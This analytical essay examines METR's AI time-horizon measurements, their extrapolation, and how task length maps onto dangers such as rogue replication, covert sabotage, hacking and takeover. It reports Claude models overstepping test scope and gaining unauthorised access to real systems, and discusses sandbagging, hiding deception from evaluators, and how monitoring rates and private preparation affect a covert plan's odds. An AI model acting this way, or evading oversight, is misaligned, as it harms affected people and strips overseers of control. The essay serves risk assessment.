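The new tasks let METR measure beyond the old limit, but their human times are less reliable. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of these times are estimates. This is understandable, because timing four people on a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of skilled work, about a sixth of all the human time behind the original suite.

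Faisal also cites a report from The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. This can be consistent with a 27-hour horizon, because a model can finish some week-long tasks without finishing half of them. On the illustrative curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on a 40-hour task about 42% of the time.

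The 3.6-month doubling time is about 110 days, which is shorter than the January figure for models since 2023 but longer than the January figure for models since 2024. The three releases therefore don't show a steadily shortening doubling time, but they all show horizons doubling much faster in recent years than the seven-month average since 2019.

Joining the top figures from the two latest suites into one line gives a misleading growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. An increase from 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year is fivefold, or one doubling about every five months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 54 hours. The gap is probably because the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time, so Opus 4.5 would have scored below 320 minutes on them.

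### Cotra's forecast

The same difference between suites makes Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 hard to grade. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because growth might have sped up. The reported 27 hours falls between her 20th percentile of 15 hours and her 80th of 40.

In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it. This second guess may be nearly right on the scale of the old suite, which can no longer measure such models, because a horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 96 hours by the end of December. It looks like an overreaction next to the 27-hour figure, and her first guess was nearly right on the new suite.

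She had also expected METR's staff to struggle to create new tasks that could measure the best models through the end of the year. They did produce a figure, but most of the human times used for it were estimates, and the tasks seem harder than the old ones.

### One extrapolation

A time horizon that starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach one working month (167 hours) after 2.6 doublings, or between nine and ten months, around September 2027. It would reach one working year (2,000 hours) after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

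This assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that the tasks remain similar in kind, and that METR could still build and score a 2,000-hour task. It also refers to 50% success. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected from their own trend that the horizon would reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so the new date is at least nine months earlier than their range.

The projected dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered for the human times, the horizon would reach a working month and a working year only about four months later. If instead the horizon doubled every seven months, as in the long-run trend, it would reach a working month in about 18 months and a working year in more than three and a half years.

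### How a time horizon differs from t

A 27-hour horizon doesn't make a system a 27-hour AGI, because the tasks behind the figure all come from one kind of work, and each has a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. METR's suites don't include negotiation, therapy or founding companies, all of which count towards Ngo's t.

The two scales also compare AI with people differently. A 27-hour AGI has to beat most experts, whereas a model with a 27-hour time horizon on METR's scale only has to reach the pass mark about half the time on tasks that take successful people 27 hours. It gets no credit for doing better work than they did.

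People also fail many of the tasks used to measure a model's 50% time horizon. In the original suite, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, or 51%. Those attempts covered tasks of many lengths, so the figure can't be compared directly with a model's 50% success rate at its horizon. Still, it means that a model that fails half of its attempts at that length could be doing as well as the typical person METR hired for the same task, or better.

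## Pairing particular dangers with task lengths

How much risk a time horizon of 27 hours implies depends on how long a particular dangerous task would take. People who use time horizons to judge risk rely on a four-step argument that they rarely write out.

1. A danger requires an AI system to complete some project.
2. The project has a length, which is the time it would take skilled people.
3. A system whose time horizon is far below that length can't complete the project.
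4. So a short time horizon is evidence that the danger isn't possible yet.

Comparing an AI system's horizon with the length of a dangerous task can show that the danger is some way off, but not that it has arrived. Suppose that breaking into a company's network would take a skilled intruder 120 working hours, and that the best AI system has a horizon of two hours. The company then has good reason to think that the system couldn't break in on its own. If a later system reaches 200 hours, the company loses that reason, but it still doesn't know whether the system would try to break in, or whether it could, since a real intrusion may be harder than a test task of the same length.

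The word "can't" in step 3 is also too strong. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 26 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a 14% chance on a 20-hour task and a 2.7% chance on a task that takes a working month. If it could make 50 independent attempts at the month-long task, the chance of at least one success would be about 75%.

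Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 75% is too high. Whether a system gets 50 attempts also depends on the danger. One that tries to tamper with its developer's records might get caught the first time it fails, whereas one that looks for weaknesses in its own copy of a program can fail any number of times without anyone noticing.

### METR's 20-hour mark

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is the fullest attempt to apply this argument. It covered AI research automation, sabotage inside an AI developer, and rogue replication, in which an AI system keeps itself running independently of humans and evades shutdown. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the evaluation a big step forward in judging whether new or near-future models could cause a catastrophic loss of control, but warned that the approach would need considerable work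 as models became more capable.

METR concluded that small further improvements on GPT-5 were very unlikely to lead to AI research automation or rogue replication, unless progress departed sharply from its trend. In November 2025 it repeated the assessment for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, and this time included a figure in hours in its conclusion.

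A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, so METR wanted to know how capable OpenAI's systems might become over the next six months. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similar model 60 days before the release. It deliberately chose a pessimistic projection, the 97.5th percentile, which gave a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of projecting the trend would give horizons below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours was too short for a model to pose either danger.

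METR defined AI research automation as AI making researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. However quickly the AI works, researchers can't become more than ten times faster if checking and correcting its output takes a tenth of their former working time. METR thought checking would take at least that long in some areas, so AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. It doubted that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be reliable enough. The model's 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, or five hours, and the model would still fail more than a fifth of the time on some day-long tasks.

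METR gave reasons to think rogue replication would require high capability, but did not assign the project a task length. A rogue system would have opponents, such as police and fraud-prevention teams, and METR expected it to need much more complex operations and far better reliability than METR's tests required. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo had similarly expected AI to pass replication tests before it could hide from cloud providers that looked for it.

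METR also thought its tests overstated AI systems' abilities. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. METR therefore treated a measured horizon as a rough upper bound on what a system could do in the real world.

These are sensible reasons, but the 20-hour mark is still a judgment. METR can time people on programming tasks, but nobody can time a skilled person on rogue replication, because it requires a program to keep itself running on other people's computers, which no person has ever had to do. Criminals who run online frauds do some of the same work, but they don't have to keep a very large model running.

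### Past 20 hours

Public models had a 27-hour time horizon in November 2026, which is past METR's threshold. The horizon would probably be longer on the older tasks.

METR's worst case was also close to what happened. METR projected an upper bound of 13 hours and 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that February. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the newer suite, which gave GPT-5 a figure 55% higher than the old one did.

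Passing 20 hours means that nobody can use that comparison to rule out either danger any longer. It doesn't show that either is now possible, because METR had said only that 20 hours was too little.

The old suite could not have shown where the dangerous level was. To find the upper limit of its scale, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes when METR excluded seven tasks that seemed faulty. Both figures are below 20 hours, even though the composite combines the luckiest results. The suite could show that a model was far below the dangerous level, which was all METR needed in 2025.

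Companies have had to find other evidence since then. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk through automated research, but most of its autonomy tests had reached their ceiling by the time METR reviewed the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. People who work with a model every day notice things that a test can miss, but 16 opinions are weak evidence for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

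Evaluators can now also measure the acceleration of AI research directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR's tenfold threshold concerns a different quantity, how fast researchers work. Researchers who work ten times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

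Anthropic doesn't state its warning threshold in hours either. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model reaches the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

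With a threshold of this kind, a company does not have to guess how many hours of work would be dangerous. But it can observe an acceleration only after the acceleration has begun, whereas a time horizon could in principle give warning years ahead.

### Large-scale hacking

No one seems to have published a task length for large-scale hacking, although it looks like the easiest danger to measure. Skilled people do this work for a living, and some of METR's test tasks already come from cybersecurity.

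It is hard to give hacking a single task length, partly because targets differ so much. Breaking into a neglected office server may take an hour, while breaking into a well-defended bank may take several months. The length for any one target also changes when defenders fix a weakness or attackers find a new one.

A large attack may also consist of many short intrusions. If each of ten thousand poorly defended organisations takes four hours to break into, the campaign adds up to 40,000 hours of human work, but no part of it requires a horizon much longer than four hours. A campaign that has to stay coordinated while defenders respond is harder to divide this way.

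A direct trial avoids some of these problems. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges that METR set agents for its risk assessment in early 2026, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Such a trial shows how an agent copes with one real set of defences, and nobody has to convert the difficulty into hours. It has the opposite limitation from a time horizon, because the result may not carry over to any other target.

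### Covert sabotage inside a developer

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and test other models. A misaligned model could sabotage some of this work without anyone noticing, for example by making the results of a safety test look more reassuring than they should.

METR assessed the danger of sabotage for GPT-5 but left most of that assessment out of its evaluation three months later. It had found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to assess, and thought that a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. METR conceded that undetected sabotage could contribute to a takeover even if neither AI research automation nor rogue replication were possible.

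Sabotage would be hard to match to a single task length because it includes projects of very different sizes. Corrupting one result could take minutes, while steering a company's research programme in a chosen direction could take years. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also covers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. A model that can do a six-hour task well can presumably do it slightly badly. Making the errors look honest is the difficult part, and a time horizon doesn't measure that ability.

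Anthropic built its case on arguments other than task length. It first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. It then argued that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the remaining cases. One limitation it listed was that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

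Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

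In October 2026 the low-risk judgment still depended, like the four-step argument, on the models not yet being able to do the dangerous thing, but it didn't express that limit as a number of hours. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low. At the pace METR has measured since, horizons grow about tenfold in the time between those two reviews. A judgment that depends on limited capabilities needs renewing with each new generation of models, whereas one that depended on good alignment or strong safeguards might last longer.

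Sabotage also makes the test results harder to trust, because a model that could deceive its developer might be able to fail tasks on purpose, which would make its measured horizon too short. METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem, and found none. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it hadn't verified, that nobody had trained the model in a way that directly pressured it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able or inclined to mislead it significantly without leaving signs, but admitted that its evidence for this was weak.

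This check may have been enough for a model with a time horizon of under three hours, because METR had other reasons to think the model was not very good at deception. The check becomes less convincing as models improve, since the models most capable of sabotage are also the most capable of hiding it from a test.

### Open takeover

The nearest thing to a proposed task length for a takeover in which AI systems openly overpower humanity is Ngo's level for superintelligence in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, which is a year of work by all eight billion people. Ngo did not say that a takeover would require this much. A system at that level would win a contest with humanity almost by definition, but a weaker one might win too. Small groups of army officers have seized national governments after some months of planning, although they already had soldiers and tanks.

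Kwa and colleagues worried about a much shorter horizon of one month. A year of work by eight billion people is about 16 trillion hours, roughly 100 billion times one person's working month. The one-month figure is an estimate of where catastrophe becomes conceivable, while the larger figure is an estimate of where resistance becomes hopeless. Nobody has a well-supported figure between the two.

A takeover is hard to pair with a task length partly because it isn't a set task. Byrnes pointed out in his exchange with Ngo that a person who wants to make money, do science or take over the world can choose which avenues to explore. Such a project is only as long as its easiest route, and nobody knows all the routes. A very capable system might find a shorter route than any analyst had considered, and governments might block the routes that analysts had worried about.

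METR doesn't give a task length for takeover. It treats AI research automation and rogue replication as precursors, and expects takeover risk to be low overall while AI systems can do neither. This makes the risk easier to assess, because engineering work and evading shutdown are closer than takeover to what evaluators can test. But the conclusion holds only if most routes to takeover require one of the two precursors, and METR names sabotage as a possible exception.

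### Disempowerment without a project

The dangers so far all involve a system that sets out to do something. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a different kind, where people lose control of their societies even though no AI system tries to take it.

They start by observing that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, institutions will need humans less and have less reason to look after them. People could still vote and own shares, but these powers would weaken too, because fewer people would understand or take part in important decisions. The losses would also reinforce each other. For example, companies that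 no longer need human workers could use their wealth to influence the laws.

A town council might start by using AI to sort planning applications, which takes a few minutes for each one. Later it lets the system draft replies, then recommend decisions, then prepare the budget. After ten years, nobody on the staff can check the system's work, and the councillors approve whatever it recommends. In all that time, no system has carried out a project even ten days long. A short time horizon would have given no warning of this, because step 1 of the argument doesn't apply.

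A defender of task length could reply that the later stages still require capable systems. While AI can do only hour-long tasks, organisations need people to plan the work, combine the results and notice problems, and those people keep some influence. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with a world where AI can replace humans in nearly every role. A system with a one-hour horizon can't replace the people who run a hospital, for example.

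That reply is right about the most extreme outcome. A time horizon gives some idea of how much human work AI could replace, and so how far the process could go. It doesn't indicate when people would lose control, because that also depends on who owns the systems, what the law requires people to decide for themselves and how readily they hand decisions over. Some of the most important decisions also take only minutes. The choices of loan officers and news editors, repeated millions of times, help determine who gets credit and what people read.

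### Motive, access and defences

A system whose horizon exceeds the length of a dangerous project can carry it out only if it also has a motive and access, and if the defences against it fail. Some incidents in 2026 show how much these conditions matter.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Its behaviour differed between runs even though its time horizon was the same in all of them.

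In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The usual safeguards were off in these tests too. Correct settings would have prevented all four incidents without making the models less capable.

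Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases of similar or greater severity. Most of those transcripts probably gave the models no opportunity to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often they would if they had one. The first stage of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.

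One of the four incidents took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR later put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, well below the 20 hours it had considered too short for rogue replication. Getting into one poorly protected system is a much smaller project than surviving independently, so a model far below the level needed for catastrophe can still do real damage.

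People have also disagreed about motive. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A model that believes it is attacking a simulation may have no harmful goal, and measuring its time horizon more exactly wouldn't settle whether it had one.

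METR studies capability and motive separately for this reason, and results about one can't substitute for results about the other. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its assessment in those months of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. To study whether agents would attempt harmful actions, METR rates real incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. On capability, it reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take humans weeks, in which they recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

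Access also changes the length of the project, so capability and opportunity are hard to separate completely. The break-in that takes an outsider 120 hours might take someone with a password an afternoon. An AI agent that a company has given access to its code, email and servers already has what that outsider is trying to get. A company that gives its agents more permissions can therefore make a danger feasible for a system whose horizon hasn't changed. It can also lengthen the project by restricting those permissions or improving its security. A task length for a danger is only meaningful with a description of what the system can already access.

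### Which steps the critics attack

Critics of time horizons attack different parts of the four-step argument. Some objections imply that a short horizon could understate the danger, because many systems may be able to divide a long project between them, while others imply that a long horizon could overstate it, because real work may be much messier than test tasks.

| Objection | Part of the argument it attacks |
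|---|---|
| An expert who knows the system may need hours where a newcomer needs weeks | The project has a definite length in human time |
| Many copies of an AI could each do a short part of a long project | A system with a short horizon can't complete a long project |
| A system may be much better or worse at persuasion or strategy than at software | A horizon measured on software applies to the dangerous project |
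| Succeeding half the time isn't enough when one failure ruins the plan | The 50% horizon is the right figure to compare with the project's length |
| Real projects have unclear goals, slow feedback and errors that nobody can undo | A test task and a real project of equal length are equally hard |
| AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen horizons much faster than the trend suggests | "Not possible yet" leaves enough time to prepare |

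## Reliability, and whether equal steps on the scale are equal

A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails about half of its attempts at tasks that take people 27 hours. A programmer can often tolerate this failure rate by checking the result and running the model again. But METR notes that an AI may need to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. A misaligned AI would also need high reliability to carry out a plot that would fail the first time anyone noticed it.

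The 99% horizon would be a better guide to such plots, but nobody has measured it. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, and its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If scoring errors made 2% of them impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. For now, researchers can only estimate the horizon by extending a curve from the success rates that METR can measure, and the estimate depends on how the risk of failure builds up during a long task.

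### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human time, however much of the task it has already done. A radioactive atom likewise has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however old it is. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row, which explains how a system could manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one that just combines two of them.

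On this model, the length of task that an agent completes with probability p is:

T<sub>p</sub> = T<sub>50</sub> × ln p / ln 0.5

For p = 0.8, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322, so a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours. For p = 0.99, the ratio is 0.0145, so its 99% horizon is 23 minutes.

Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be about 22 months, and a model could do 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability in the autumn of 2028.

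He thought the risk was constant because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which have to succeed, and current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The half-life curve seemed to fit METR's results roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, although he had not compared them formally.

The two curves give different success rates for long tasks. A 100-hour task is 3.7 half-lives for a model with a 27-hour horizon, so the exponential curve gives an 8% chance of success. The logistic curve gives 24%, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. It falls more slowly because it implies that each extra hour adds less risk than the one before.

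### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord noticed that people did not fit his model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. People may be better at fixing their earlier mistakes. The data also mixed stronger and weaker people, and Ord pointed out that this alone could produce the same pattern.

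Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. The curve has an extra number, k, and the risk of failure stays constant over time if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones) and about 0.37 for people. He took the low human value to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Larger models failed less often overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

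This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The following figures, for a model with a 27-hour horizon, show how much depends on the choice of curve.

| | Constant risk | Logistic | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
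| Chance of success on a 100-hour task | 8% | 24% | 22% |
| Chance of success on a 167-hour task | 1.4% | 17% | 13% |

The logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree about long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost six. The gap is wider in the fits to real models, where Ord put the Weibull figure at a twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, so the results don't favour either. He estimated that it would take more than 10,000 easy tasks to distinguish the curves by the models' rare failures. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve, but thought the bigger lesson might be that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

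Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon. Even a few of them flatten the fitted logistic curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

Estimates differ even more at 80%, so quoting an 80% horizon to the minute is far too precise. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss distinguished between a task of average difficulty for its length and a task picked at random, which may be unusually hard. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method was closer to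 the random-task version, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that put 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures.

### What repeated runs can show

Hamilton and Ord inferred what happens during a task from a curve that compares different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a curve can't show whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

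Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for a model, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 5 hours. Within each task, the risk of failure per hour is constant. The model succeeds on 73% of 5-hour tasks, 59% of 10-hour tasks, 47% of 20-hour tasks and 38% of 40-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave 73% at 5 hours would give only 8% at 40. The model solves almost no hard tasks at 40 hours, so nearly all of its successes at that length are on easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would think that the risk falls as a task goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

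Running each task twice can separate the two explanations. In this example, the model succeeds twice in a row on 47% of 10-hour tasks, which is the same as its success rate for a single run at 20 hours. This is the result when the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. If the risk fell during a task, two 10-hour runs would succeed less often than one 20-hour run, because the model would have to get through the riskier early part twice. If the risk rose, the two shorter runs would succeed more often.

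Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no model with clear evidence of falling risk. The results suggested rising risk for all five leading models in the original data and for nine of ten in the newer data. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing, the results suggested rising risk for none of those ten.

The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm the second assumption, because no task appears in it at several lengths. If that assumption is wrong, Zhao's result may only mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Zhao suggests cutting off one long task at several points and running each version repeatedly.

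*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured reliability step by step, found that the risk accelerates during a run and that performance can collapse within sixteen steps when an agent directs itself. But those steps are the AI's own actions, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the number of actions a task requires can differ considerably from what the time it takes a human would suggest.

Ord may therefore have abandoned the constant risk too soon as an account of what happens inside a task. The slower decline of the other two curves is still the better guess for success on a random 100-hour task, because it includes the differences between tasks. But a particular dangerous project may be unusually easy or hard for AI given its length, and the length alone doesn't show which.

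### When a tenfold rise is a small one

Forecasts of when AI will manage month-long projects usually assume that each doubling of the horizon takes about as much improvement as the last. METR's logistic fit relies on a similar assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans take to complete it.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes contradicts this assumption. They used a spline, a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, instead of a straight line, and it was close to straight everywhere else. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved only a little, because 30-minute tasks are barely harder for it than 3-minute ones. Growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement, but both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on METR's chart.

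The spline predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did, by all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch barely affects today's figures.

The shape of the curve matters more for extrapolation, because nobody knows it beyond about a day. METR's January suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue for longer tasks. From 27 hours to a working month is 2.6 doublings, which takes nine to ten months at the recent pace. If each of those doublings required half as much improvement as before, a month-long horizon would arrive in about five months. If each required twice as much, it would take about 19 months. If another flat stretch as long as the first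 began at 27 hours, it would extend to about 400 hours. A system could then go from three-day tasks to two-month tasks with very little improvement, which would leave very little warning.

The shape of growth over time is also uncertain. Moss found that four growth curves fitted METR's results about equally well. Steady exponential growth put a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while one of the accelerating curves put it in November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, their dates were more than two and a half years apart. According to METR, the AI Futures Project's model can put the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on how much harder or easier each successive doubling is assumed to become.

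Perhaps no scale of AI capability has equal steps. Such scales may be only ordinal, like the finishing order of a race, which shows who was faster but not by how much. If so, a rising line shows that models are improving, but its shape doesn't show whether progress is speeding up.

Time horizons have a fixed unit, unlike exam scores, but equal amounts of time needn't be equal amounts of ability. After METR's correction in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress, which is hard to believe. Counting in doublings is more sensible, and gives about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 and just over one from there to Opus 4.6. But it's also an assumption that each doubling is an equal step in ability, and the flat stretch suggests that this is wrong for at least some of METR's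 tasks.

An ordinal scale is enough for some purposes. An evaluator who says that a system that can handle two-hour tasks falls far short of a 120-hour break-in only needs to know that longer tasks are generally harder. Predicting when a system will manage the break-in also requires assuming that the pattern of past growth will continue. That pattern has held fairly well for software so far, but the scale does not guarantee that it will hold for tasks that take months.

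### One attempt or many

How reliable a system must be to carry out a dangerous plan depends mostly on what happens when it fails. Suppose the plan is a 100-hour project, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has a chance p of completing it in one attempt. After each failure, the defenders have a chance q of noticing and shutting the model down. Otherwise it starts again. If attempts are independent, the model's chance of eventually succeeding is p / (p + q − pq).

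| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Eventual success if p is 8% (constant risk) | Eventual success if p is 24% (logistic) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 24% |
| 50% | 15% | 39% |
| 10% | 47% | 76% |
| 1% | 90% | 97% |

The choice of curve changes the risk threefold when every failure alerts the defenders, but it hardly matters when almost none does, because even a model that usually fails will probably succeed eventually. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the danger greatly even if the model stays the same. On the constant-risk figures, noticing half of the failures instead of 1% cuts the model's chance of success from 90% to 15%.

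Real attempts aren't independent, so the figures in the lower rows are too high for a single target. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. GPT-5 never solved about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would probably not have helped much. An attacker that doesn't care which target it hits can move on to another when it fails. If a model can always break into a third of targets, there is a 98% chance that ten targets picked at random will include at least one of them.

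The same consistency helps a system that has to succeed several times in a row. Zhao cites a finding by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. If runs were independent and every task carried the same constant risk, it would be four times shorter. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the finding gives about 12 hours, while the constant-risk assumption gives about 7.

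Some dangers arise only if an AI system succeeds many times in a row. A system hiding from its developer, for example, has to avoid detection every day. If it had a 99% chance of getting through each day, it would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, unless spare copies survived elsewhere. For this reason, METR seems right to expect that rogue replication would require far better reliability than its tests did.

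However, not every mistake in a covert plan is visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the system: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. An agent that prepares in private can correct most of its errors before anyone sees them. It needs high reliability only for the few actions that others can observe, so a plan with 100 hours of private preparation and one visible hour may be much more feasible than one with 101 visible hours.

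High-reliability horizons indicate when a plan would probably work. A defender also needs to know when it would almost certainly fail, which depends on the part of the curve where success rates are low. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the chance of success in a single attempt drops below 1% at about 180 hours if the risk of failure is constant, 630 hours on the Weibull curve and 5,600 hours (nearly three working years) on the logistic curve. These lengths are far beyond anything METR has tested. But on all three curves, the model would have more than a 1% chance of completing a one-month project even in a single attempt, so a company that would accept no more than a 1% chance of a catastrophe could not use a 27-hour horizon to rule out such a project.

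## Whose hours set the length of a task

The length of a task depends on who does it. Suppose a legal translator who knows Polish needs ten hours to translate a Polish contract into English. A translator who has worked for the same client for years might need four, and an English lawyer who speaks no Polish would need years, nearly all of them spent learning the language. Calling the translation "a ten-hour task" is therefore meaningful only if we specify who would do it.

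When an analyst compares the length of a dangerous project with a model's time horizon, both figures have to be based on the same kind of person. Suppose a security consultant estimates that a break-in would take the best intruders she knows 30 hours. If the people METR hires would need five times as long, the break-in is a 150-hour task on METR's scale. A model with a 27-hour horizon is a long way from that, although it would look almost ready if the analyst used the consultant's estimate.

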